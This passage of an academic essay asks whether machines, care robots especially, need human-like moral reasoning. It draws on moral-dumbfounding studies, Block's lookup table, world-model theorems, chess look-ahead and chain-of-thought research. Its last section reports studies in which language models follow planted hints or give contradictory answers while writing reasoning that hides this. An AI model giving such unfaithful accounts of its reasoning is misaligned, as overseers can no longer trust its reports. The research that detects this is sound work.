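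The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Haidt and his colleagues never published their study in a peer-reviewed journal, and it was the only study of the effect for almost two decades. McHugh, McGann and colleagues repeated the interviews with four different stories in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017). People admitted to having no reason in 17% of cases and fell back on declarations like "it's just wrong" in another 9%. In two computer versions, 20% and 16% chose an answer admitting they had no reason. Haidt's 68% includes everyone who held on to their judgment, so much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted.

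A more basic objection is that people may have had good reasons all along. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate the story's believability from 0 to 100. The students believed that the pair would keep their secret (83), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences (20). In a second study, 21 of 28 students condemned the pair, and none of the 19 who then heard the counterarguments changed their minds. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason, yet none of the 21 believed that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured to drop their reasons or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm was done. In a third study, Royzman and colleagues excluded people who doubted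 the story or who thought such an act could be wrong without harming anyone, and the rate of dumbfounding fell to about zero.

McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, reply that this method excludes too many people, because someone who ticks a reason on a list may never have used it. They put its rate of false exclusions at 50%, compared with less than 10% for their own method, which still finds some dumbfounded people. They attribute dumbfounding to people learning that certain acts are wrong without ever discussing why, as tends to happen with taboos. They mention a Scottish parliament committee that took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults.

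People may also struggle to explain a moral judgment because their reason for it is too broad to put into words. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that people in Madagascar who expect incest to cause failed crops and overturned canoes also could not say why it would. The anthropologists interpret incest as a threat to the whole kinship system, which sets out how people should treat one another. They suggest that something similar may explain why Haidt's American participants could not give their reasons.

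The evidence for Haidt's idea that the judgment comes from a flash of disgust is also weak. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a 2015 review, describes an analysis of more than 50 experiments in which researchers made people feel disgusted before they judged someone's conduct. The disgust shifted their judgments by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and this effect disappeared after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

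On the other side, Haidt and Bjorklund (2008), as quoted in the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, reported that giving people a second mental task made them more dumbfounded but didn't change their judgments. This result would make sense if people needed their full attention to find reasons but not to reach a judgment. The safest conclusion is that people often judge before they can give reasons, but rarely have no reasons.

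### Principles people follow but cannot state

The Julie and Mark story has another flaw. If someone's principle is simply that brothers and sisters must not have sex, she states it in full by saying that, and being unable to defend it further doesn't show that she judged without it. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) made this criticism in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* and designed an experiment to avoid the problem. They first established which principles people's judgments followed, then asked people for their reasons.

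They used pairs of stories that differed in one respect. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a runaway boxcar, so that his body slows it and saves five people further down the track. In another, Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track to save the five, but the lever also drops a man onto that track, where the boxcar hits him. Both men kill one person to save five, but Evan uses the death as a means, while Dennis only foresees it.

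On a website, 332 people rated such actions from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). They then had to explain why they had rated one story in a pair as worse than the other. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the average ratings differed significantly in the direction that one of three principles predicted. The explanations, 526 in all, varied far more:

| Principle | Gave an adequate reason | Unsure how to justify it | Denied any moral difference |
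|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Harm by physical contact is worse | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% |

Most people could state the principle about acts and omissions. Many could state the principle about contact but didn't want to defend it, and one participant guessed he had been fooled because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man. Fewer than a third could explain their judgments about means and side effects, even with both stories in front of them. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) examines the same principle in a large online sample. Cushman and Greene (2011) add that some of these patterns of judgment appear by early childhood.

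The design is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at detecting it, because someone who states a principle correctly may have worked it out only when asked. The differences between the ratings were also small, at half a point on the seven-point scale for Evan and Dennis. The hidden principle may not be a moral one. Cushman and Young (2011) found evidence that the distinction between means and side effects first affects how people represent an event in non-moral terms, and that their moral judgment follows from that representation.

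The steps people take can differ from the steps they report, which matters for premise 4 because "in much the same way humans do" could refer to either. If engineers built a robot from people's explanations, they would give it the principle about acts and omissions and probably leave out the one about means and side effects. If they worked from people's judgments instead, they might include a principle about contact that many people reject once they notice it.

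### Greene's two processes

The psychologist Joshua Greene has long argued that people have two ways of reaching a moral judgment. His best-known evidence comes from two dilemmas. In one, a person can flip a switch to send a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people in a wide range of cultures think pushing the man is worse. Greene argues that the thought of pushing sets off a fast emotional response against it, while slower, controlled thinking favours saving more lives. Most people don't override the emotional response, although they can.

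In 2001, Greene and his colleagues ran two experiments, each with nine people, in which they scanned participants' brains while they considered 60 dilemmas. Dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in areas associated with emotion, and people seemed to take longer when they approved of the harmful action. Later analysis traced that difference in time to a few dilemmas in which almost nobody approved of the harm. In 2008, Greene and colleagues tested the theory more directly by having people watch for a particular digit in a moving stream of numbers while they decided. As the theory predicts, the extra task slowed judgments in favour of saving more lives and left the others unaffected, but it didn't make the slowed judgments less common.

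In *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019), Bago and De Neys had people answer each moral dilemma twice, first under time pressure while remembering something else, and then with time to think. Most of those who chose to save more lives in their final answer had already done so in their first. So concern for the greater number can also be intuitive, and quick judgments need not be crude.

Greene once suggested that people might have an inborn aversion to causing harm at close range. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017), he instead attributes this aversion mainly to learning, through general systems that also govern other habits.

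### Where intuitions come from

If intuitions are learned, an immediate judgment can still rest on a great deal of earlier thought. In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, whose title plays on Haidt's, the philosopher Peter Railton (2014) argues that the emotional system is a flexible learning system that constantly updates its picture of what is good and bad in a situation, rather than a set of fixed responses. In his main example, a defence lawyer has overwhelming evidence but senses that she is losing the jury, so she drops her usual detached style, speaks with feeling and wins. She couldn't have said at first what was wrong, but years in court had taught her to notice it. Railton says that Julie and Mark were playing Russian roulette with their relationship. People who condemn them may be responding to a real risk that they can't put into words, much as Huckleberry Finn couldn't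 put into words what he was responding to in Jim.

Railton's lawyer learned from experience, but people can also train their intuitions by reasoning, a point McHugh and colleagues take from the psychologists David Pizarro and Paul Bloom. Someone works out a rule deliberately and applies it in one situation after another until she no longer has to think about it. A new nurse may have to remind herself to ask why a patient is refusing a drug, and after a year she does it automatically. On this account, even if Haidt's participants judged instantly, their judgments could have come from earlier reasoning, either their own or their parents'.

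Greene agrees that intuitions can be intelligent, but only if the learner has good data, meaning cases representative of those it will meet later, and good training, meaning feedback that reflects the values that matter. In his analogy, learning to fish in the Caribbean may adequately prepare someone for fishing in the Mediterranean but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* raises a related objection, that philosophers who rely on a moral intuition must still give a reason for trusting it, however sophisticated the learning behind it.

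Greene explains the limits of intuition with a distinction that computer scientists also use. In model-free learning, the learner stores a value V for an action and adjusts it after each result:

V ← V + α(r − V)

where r is how good the result was and α, between 0 and 1, is how much a single result counts. In model-based decision-making, the learner predicts what the action would lead to and works out its value from that:

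V = Σ P(o) × U(o)

where P(o) is the probability of each outcome o, and U(o) is how good it would be.

Suppose a nurse starts with no view about coaxing a resident to take a pill (V = 0), each success counts as 1, and α is 0.5. Three successes raise V to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and coaxing feels right. Then the resident says the pill made her dizzy. The stored value is still 0.875 and will fall only after something goes wrong. If the nurse instead uses her knowledge of dizziness and falls to predict what might happen, she lowers the value immediately. Real intuitions are richer than one stored number, and an experienced nurse may feel alarm at the word "dizzy", but only because she has met similar cases before.

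This gives premise 4 some support. Past cases are least likely to be representative in the unforeseen situations that premise 1 describes, so an agent that relied only on trained reactions would be at its weakest there. It would also need to predict and compare outcomes, and people combine this with trained reactions. But predicting outcomes isn't unique to people, since chess programs do it at every move. The combination may therefore be necessary in practice without being distinctively human.

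### Denying a capacity because it isn't human

People who compare machines with humans often worry about anthropomorphism, or seeing human qualities where there are none. Millière and Rathkopf describe the opposite mistake, anthropocentric bias, and divide it into two kinds.

One mistake, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a system that fails a test lacks the capacity being tested, when something else may have caused the failure. A student who knows the subject may fail an exam from nerves. An animal may recognise itself in a mirror but not care enough to wipe a mark off its face. Researchers have found similar effects in language models, which can be better at telling good grammar from bad than at answering questions about grammar. Similarly, the judgments of Cushman's participants followed the distinction between means and side effects, though most of them couldn't explain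 it. Nobody would conclude that they lacked the principle, so a machine's poor explanation of a decision isn't enough to show that it had no good reason for it.

Millière and Rathkopf call the other kind mechanistic chauvinism, and sum it up in the slogan "all cognitive kinds are human cognitive kinds". It is the mistake of concluding that a machine that does as well as people isn't really competent because it uses a different method, meaning different steps and not just different physical parts. In their example, a model that had memorised a huge table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. A model that had learned a general way of adding would be competent, even if no human had ever added that way. They accept that research has to start from human abilities, since those are the ones people know best, but they deny that a machine's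 ability must resemble a human one to count as an ability.

A defender of premise 4 therefore has to show that a machine's steps fail somewhere that human steps would not, rather than just that they are unfamiliar. This is harder to check in ethics than in arithmetic. Anyone can test an unfamiliar method of addition on new sums, because there are other ways to find the right answers. For a new moral problem, the only check may be the judgment of other people, who have to follow the machine's reasons well enough to criticise them. That is a good practical argument for building machines whose reasons people can understand, but such a machine could still reason in a non-human way if it then translated its reasons accurately into human terms.

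## Whether capable behaviour requires a particular inner process

A machine that reasons in an unfamiliar way is still reasoning. More radically, a machine might be able to do everything a good nurse does without reasoning at all. If so, nobody could infer what must happen inside a care robot just from what it has to be able to do.

### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that could hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour without thinking. English has finitely many words and people can type only so fast, so the number of conversations that fit into an hour is finite. An enormous team of programmers writes down every one of them in which one party always replies sensibly. The machine then works as follows:

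1. A person types a sentence.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence.
3. The person types a reply.
4. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on.

If the programmers have done their job, the machine responds sensibly to every possible remark. Block still thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because they thought of every reply in advance. He compares it with a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's excellent moves are no evidence that he is clever.

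A lookup table could also control behaviour other than typing. An intelligent creature could have eyes that, like a film camera, take in a finite number of dots. A table could therefore in principle list what to do after every possible sequence of sights and sounds, and such a table could run a care robot.

Block does not conclude that an intelligent machine must work as people do. If Martians traded with us and wrote for our journals, he says, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. He claims only that some inner processes are so poor that good behaviour doesn't make up for them. His example counts against defining intelligence by behaviour, but it doesn't support premise 4.

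The machine also shows a limit of one test for reasoning, which checks whether a system gives up a conclusion that has lost its support. One line of the table could have the robot blame the pills for the resident's dizziness, and another could have it blame them less once she mentioned skipping breakfast. The robot would pass the test even though the programmers had done all the reasoning years before. Passing is therefore good evidence of reasoning only in a system that could not have stored all its answers in advance.

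### The size of the table

Suppose people used a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, and each remark was 100 words long. The number of possible strings would be

1,000¹⁰⁰ = 10³⁰⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each could store one string, there would be too few once remarks reached 27 words.

Most of these strings are gibberish. Block assumes, arbitrarily by his own account, that 10¹⁵ out of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences make sense. Halving the exponent in the same way would still leave 10¹⁵⁰ strings of 100 words. For an hour's conversation of 100 sentences, Block's total is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

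Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He also suggests ways to shrink the table. The programmers could store the conversations as a branching tree to avoid repeating shared beginnings, or limit the vocabulary to the 850 words of Basic English. But 850 words still allow about 10²⁹³ strings of 100 words, and he admits that such savings only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

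The table therefore shows that reasoning is not conceptually necessary for capable behaviour, since some possible table would produce whatever a robot has to say or do. Reasoning may still be necessary in practice, because nobody can build the table. A real machine that responds sensibly to a wide range of remarks has to produce most of its responses from a store of information much smaller than the table.

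Some AI researchers would include this requirement in the definition of intelligence. Block quotes Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. He responds by imagining a computer that tracks every particle in someone's body and calculates which keys her fingers would press. The computer would not need more memory for a longer conversation, yet he doubts that it would be intelligent. This example is less convincing than the table because the calculation would reproduce everything that happens in her brain, including whatever steps she takes when she reasons.

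The size of the table also doesn't rule out machines that rely only partly on stored conversations. Block mentions a hybrid that combines a fairly small number of them with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed a sentence containing "father", the program might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. A robot with a narrow job could do much of its work with such methods.

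### The good regulator theorem

Researchers have also tried to prove what a capable system must contain, however it was built. Conant and Ashby (1970) made a famous early attempt in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. They claimed to show that a regulator that is as successful as possible, and no more complicated than necessary, is isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two share a structure. They concluded that a brain that keeps an animal alive efficiently must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

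The proof measures success by how predictable the regulator keeps the outcome. Suppose a room can be cold, mild or hot, and the regulator tries to bring it to 21 degrees. When the room is cold, a radiator and a fan heater work equally well, so a regulator that chose between them at random would be perfectly successful. But it would be more complicated than it needed to be. The simplest successful regulator always does the same thing in the same state:

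cold → radiator on; mild → nothing; hot → window open

The theorem calls this list of responses a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the list may assign the same response to every state. A brick that holds a door open whichever way the wind blows would then count as a model of the wind. Even a list with varied responses doesn't show what would happen if the regulator did something else, and a system needs that information to compare its options.

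Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the proof covers only good regulators that are not needlessly complex, although its title claims to cover every good regulator. They prove a different theorem, in which someone first decides which states are acceptable, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. A thermostat is a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and the room stay within the acceptable states forever. An observer can then always interpret the thermostat as having beliefs about its surroundings that it updates consistently as its sensors react.

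This theorem covers many more systems, but the beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation, and another observer might attribute different ones. The beliefs can also be trivial. An observer could, for example, attribute a single unchanging belief to the brick. Virgo and colleagues use trivial beliefs to account for simple robots that seem to manage without a model.

The internal model principle in control theory is a more rigorous relative of the slogan. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains that a controller able to perfectly cancel a certain class of disturbances must, under suitable conditions, contain a working copy of whatever generates them. For example, a stabiliser that uses feedback to cancel a ship's rolling in a regular swell needs something inside it that oscillates in time with the swell. The principle does constrain what is inside the machine, but an oscillator falls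 far short of a nurse's understanding of what dizziness might lead to.

### A theorem about general agents

Richens and colleagues set out to prove something stronger, that an agent able to achieve many different long-term goals must have learned to predict its environment. They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in;
- the agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other;
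- the probability P that an action in one state leads to another given state never changes;
- the agent always makes the same choice when it has the same goal and history.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

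For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best that any agent could achieve. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about what the agent is made of or how it was trained.

They prove that someone who knows only the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

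|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

A world model here means the full set of these estimates. Their error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals.

### Getting the model out of the agent's choices

The proof works by making the agent bet. Suppose that pressing a button opens a stiff door 70% of the time. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure tells a robot to press the button ten times, returning to it after each attempt. If the robot begins by raising its left arm, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it begins by raising its right arm, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The experimenter gives it this goal for different values of k:

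| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right arm |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right arm |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left arm |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left arm |

A perfect robot switches arms when k reaches 7. The experimenter divides 7 by the ten attempts to get an estimate of 0.7, without looking inside the robot. Repeating the procedure for other actions and results gives the rest of the model.

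An imperfect robot may bet wrongly when the chances are close. If δ is 0.5, the robot can choose any bet that is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could then choose either bet when k is 6 or 7, so it might switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate would be between 0.6 and 0.8.

Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt involves pressing the button and getting a result, and raising an arm adds one more subgoal. For a robot with δ = 0.2, the maximum error in estimating the door's probability is

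√[(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) / (20 × 0.8)] ≈ 0.16

With 1,000 attempts, the depth is 2,001 and the maximum error falls to about 0.016. Even if δ were 0.9, meaning the robot might succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the error at this depth would be at most 0.046. An agent's behaviour can therefore reveal an accurate model even if the agent is quite bad at very deep goals.

The theorem's error bound is less informative for rare events. Suppose a pill makes one resident in a hundred fall. With a depth of 21 and δ = 0.2, the maximum error is about 0.035, more than three times the probability itself. The robot could meet the theorem's standard without having learned that the pill ever causes falls. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents of limited skill need not learn about improbable outcomes, but some of the most important outcomes in a care home are improbable.

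Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's standard of competence. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests the result doesn't require an agent to be competent at every goal, though the environment was tiny compared with a real building.

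### Agents with only immediate goals

The result doesn't hold if every goal must be achieved immediately after the agent's first action. Suppose the robot must open the door with a single press of one of two buttons. It only has to identify the button that is more likely to work. It would press the first button whether the chances were 70% and 20% or 90% and 80%, so its choice doesn't show what the probabilities are. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent performs perfectly on all such goals, its choices place no useful limit on any of the probabilities.

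This fits the robots that Brooks built, which moved around rooms by reacting to what their sensors registered at each moment. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to his claim that the world is its own best model, but the theorem contradicts that claim only for agents that pursue a variety of longer-term goals. A care robot that had to weigh a missed dose now against harm tonight might be such an agent, while one that only steered around furniture would not.

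### Extensions and criticisms

In 2026, several papers relaxed the theorem's assumptions. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) showed that the theorem still holds for agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is less than one half. Above that limit, an agent could toss a coin for every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is somewhat weaker for random agents. In the door example, with 1,000 attempts and δ = 0.2, the maximum error rises from 0.016 to about 0.022. Cifuentes also proved a version with much simpler goals, each a choice between only two sequences.

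Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that can't see the true state of their environment, but found this surprising enough to examine what the proof requires. None of the goals has a deadline, so once the robot has raised an arm, it can wander at random until it reaches the button and presses it. The robot needs knowledge only for its first choice, where it has to get the arithmetic of the bet right, and it could be very bad at finding its way around. Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if slow agents were penalised.

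The goals in his version also refer to the environment's true state, not to what the agent observes. A robot without sensors could therefore achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had. If the goals referred only to observations and every state looked the same, even a perfect agent wouldn't need to know any of the probabilities.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires the agent to do well only on average. His method relates the agent's losses to how often it takes the worse of two bets:

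loss = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

where w is the probability of taking the worse bet and m is how far the chances are from even. If the chances are 75% and 25%, m is 0.25, and a robot that bets wrongly one time in ten loses about 7% of the success it could have had. A small average loss therefore means few wrong bets wherever the chances are clearly unequal.

Nayebi uses this to show that agents with incomplete information need memory. Suppose two mornings look the same to the care robot at eight o'clock, but on one the resident's daughter had said at seven that the doctor stopped the prescription. If enough of the robot's tasks depend on that difference, a robot that does well must keep it in memory. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) makes a related argument without the explicit task label that earlier theorems give the agent. Those theorems recover the model by changing the label.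 Here the agent has only its own past to go on, so any information about the world has to be in its memory.

The theorems also have limits that matter for moral decisions. According to Nayebi, knowing how likely each action is to lead to each result is generally not enough to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose half the residents recover when the robot calls a doctor and half recover when it doesn't. These probabilities would be the same whether the call makes no difference to anyone or saves half the residents and harms the other half. A robot that has to explain an accident, as Malle and Scheutz require, needs that knowledge to say what it could have done to prevent it.

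Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must register differences that its tasks never test. This limit applies to morally relevant information too. If a care robot were tested only on whether residents swallowed their pills, its success would not show that it had any information about their pain.

The assumption that the environment never changes remains a serious restriction. Richens and colleagues expect messier environments only to make general competence harder, which is plausible, but premise 1 is about new people, objects and events, and a fixed list of states with fixed probabilities leaves these out.

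### Having a model and reasoning with it

Suppose a commuter always takes whichever of two buses is less likely to be late. A friend who watched her choices for long enough could learn a lot about how reliable the buses are. But the friend couldn't conclude that she thinks about probabilities, since she might choose by habit.

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that an agent's policy, the rule that connects goals and histories with actions, contains a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. Their procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it would work equally well on a lookup table that listed the right action for every goal and history. That table would contain an accurate world model in their sense but do no reasoning. It would also be impossibly large, because the number of possible goals grows very quickly with their depth. For machines that people can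 build, the theorem therefore makes it plausible that something computes the choices from a smaller store of information, but it doesn't show how.

The term "world model" makes it easy to overlook this gap. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term remains ambiguous, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, citing Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 described intelligence as building an internal model of the world that a thinker can run ahead of reality before acting. A nurse does this when she imagines the resident getting up in the night after taking the pill. A system that works this way is much closer to reasoning about the pill than one whose choices only allow somebody else to calculate the risk.

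Even simulating events before they happen would not make a machine's reasoning moral. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model can guide an agent towards any well-defined objective. A robot could use the same predictions about dizziness and falls to protect residents or to make them fall.

It would not make the reasoning human-like either. The closest result is Nayebi's proof that, under assumptions that exclude unnecessary distinctions, two agents whose losses shrink towards zero must end up drawing the same distinctions wherever these affect their decisions, though they may encode them differently. People's losses are not close to zero on most tasks, and people notice many things they don't need. If the result did apply to a person and a machine, the two would sort situations in the same way but could still reach decisions through quite different steps.

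### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is useful for studying the difference between capable behaviour and the process behind it, because a player can choose a move by calculating what will follow or by recognising the kind of move that tends to work. Traditional chess programs search explicitly through possible moves and replies. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to predict how one such program, Stockfish, would rate moves. The network played fast online games at grandmaster level without explicit search, which seemed to show that very strong play doesn't require looking ahead.

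But a network without a separate search program might still do something like searching inside. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. This network proposes moves directly from a position. They found three signs of look-ahead:

- activity associated with the squares of certain future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice;
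- some components moved information between the squares of earlier and later moves;
- a simple program that read the network's internal activity predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

The prediction alone would show only that the network contained information about future moves. The causal evidence indicates that the network also used this information to choose its move. The theorems about general agents do not establish that an agent with a model uses it in this way.

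*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that Jenner and colleagues concentrated on chess puzzles that the network solves correctly, that have a single best line, and that are hard to judge without considering future moves. They call their result an existence proof because they chose positions where look-ahead was most likely, so the result doesn't show how often the network relies on it.

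Later work found more look-ahead in the same network. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several possible lines, but that this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats the analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to find out whether the look-ahead failed or was overridden. The paper concludes that learned priors, roughly the network's general expectations about good moves, override the look-ahead.

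The network's strong play could have come from pure recognition, calculation or a mixture of the two, so its strength alone did not show how it chose its moves. Evidence from inside the network now favours a mixture. Human players also combine calculation with trained recognition, so the steps are roughly similar when described coarsely. However, a traditional program plays very strong chess differently, which makes it hard to argue that strong play requires the human combination.

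A care robot could have the same flaw as the chess network. It might accurately predict that the resident will fall if she takes her pill, and still bring the pill because bringing it usually works out well. On most days, an observer wouldn't notice that the prediction had no influence. Researchers could detect this only by changing the prediction inside the robot and seeing whether its decision changed, or by testing the robot in cases where the prediction and the habit would lead to different actions.

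## Evidence of reasoning inside current AI systems

The work on the chess network showed that researchers can look for particular steps inside a machine and test whether those steps affect its behavior. Researchers have begun to do the same with language models, the main candidates for human-like reasoning in a machine. Whether the possibility claim is true of these models depends on whether "human-like" refers to results, steps, mechanism or experience.

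### Ten disks and three pegs

METR's highest time horizon estimates are uncertain, but no model could come close to them without getting long series of dependent steps right. The best models therefore often get results like those of people who reason well. The best-known argument that this kind of success is superficial concerns older models.

Shojaee and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on puzzles that they could make harder a little at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. There are three pegs, and a stack of n disks takes at least

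2ⁿ − 1

moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. The researchers, who worked at Apple, compared reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, with similar models that answer directly. On the easiest puzzles, the direct models did as well or better. The reasoning models were ahead on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on the hardest ones both kinds scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that both had the same fundamental limitations.

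*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, objects that some of the puzzles had no solution and others had solutions too long for the models to write out. It adds that a long solution is not necessarily difficult. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but one short procedure generates them all.

Scoring models on impossible puzzles was a serious flaw. The length of the answers explains less of the models' failure. If a model writes about ten tokens (words or parts of words) per move, the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks take roughly 10,000 tokens, and Apple's limit was 64,000. Still, a person dictating that many moves from memory would probably make a mistake too, and nobody would conclude that she couldn't reason. Drawing that conclusion about a model would be what Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary oversight.

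The dispute is also a poor guide to what AI can do now. Agents in 2026 can write and run programs, and a program of a few lines solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks. Solving the puzzle this way isn't proof of reasoning either, because the program appears in many textbooks. Results on a famous puzzle can't show whether a model worked out the answer or remembered it, so researchers have to look at the steps the model took.

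### How a chain of thought comes about

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token, information passes once through a fixed series of layers, which limits how many steps the network can take before it has to write something. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result when it produces the next token. A chain of thought therefore works a little like writing down the digit to carry when adding on paper.

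Developers can get a short chain of thought by asking a model to think step by step. To get longer and more useful ones, they use reinforcement learning:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem that has a checkable answer.
2. A program checks the final answers.
3. The training procedure adjusts the network so that text like that in the successful attempts becomes more likely.

After training on many thousands of problems, the model may routinely try a second method or check its work, because these habits lead to more right answers. But none of these three steps checks whether the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the network reached its answer. Researchers have found several ways to test this.

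### Testing whether the account is true

Two tests from 2023 set the pattern for later work. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes how Turpin and colleagues gave models questions with superficial cues to an answer. The models followed the cues and wrote chains of thought that justified the answer on other grounds. Lanham and colleagues cut the chain of thought short, rephrased it or put mistakes in it. The models could often still reach the right answer, which suggests that the text had not determined it. However, a model that corrects an inserted mistake can also reach the right answer, so this test can make a chain of thought look less faithful than it is.

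Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the first kind of test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Further reinforcement learning made the chains of thought more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

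These figures don't mean that three-quarters of what Claude wrote was false. A model can follow a simple hint without any working, so it doesn't have to write anything about it. When researchers at METR tried hints that a model could use only after working something out, the models nearly always wrote the working down. A chain of thought is therefore more trustworthy when the problem is too hard to solve without one. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though that study used only one kind of hint. It also cites evidence that the text a model writes while thinking may be more faithful than the answer it then shows the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about this gap.

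Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested pairs of questions such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. This happened with 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode. The 0.04% figure is a share of all question pairs, so it isn't directly comparable with Claude's apparently much worse result in Anthropic's test. That test counted only answers that a hint had changed and measured how many of them mentioned the hint.

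Cushman, Young and Hauser found that people's accounts of their reasoning are often incomplete too. So an unfaithful chain of thought doesn't show that a model reasons differently from a person. But it does mean that text that reads like a person thinking aloud is weak evidence that the model followed the steps it describes.

### Tracing the steps inside

To find steps that a model doesn't write down, researchers examine its activations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes for each token at each layer. Many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these lists, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers. Researchers call such a direction a feature. If h is the list at some layer and v is the feature for a concept, they can strengthen or weaken the concept by changing the list to

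h + αv

with α above or below zero, and then let the network continue. If its answer changes in the way one would expect, the concept was probably helping to determine it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed the statement that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. Features for Texas, which the statement doesn't mention, activated features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model's answer changed to Sacramento. The model had therefore taken two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The researchers also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the answer depended partly on a learned association between the two cities.

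The same researchers looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. It used two routes at once:

- one route estimated the size of the total, which is somewhere in the nineties;
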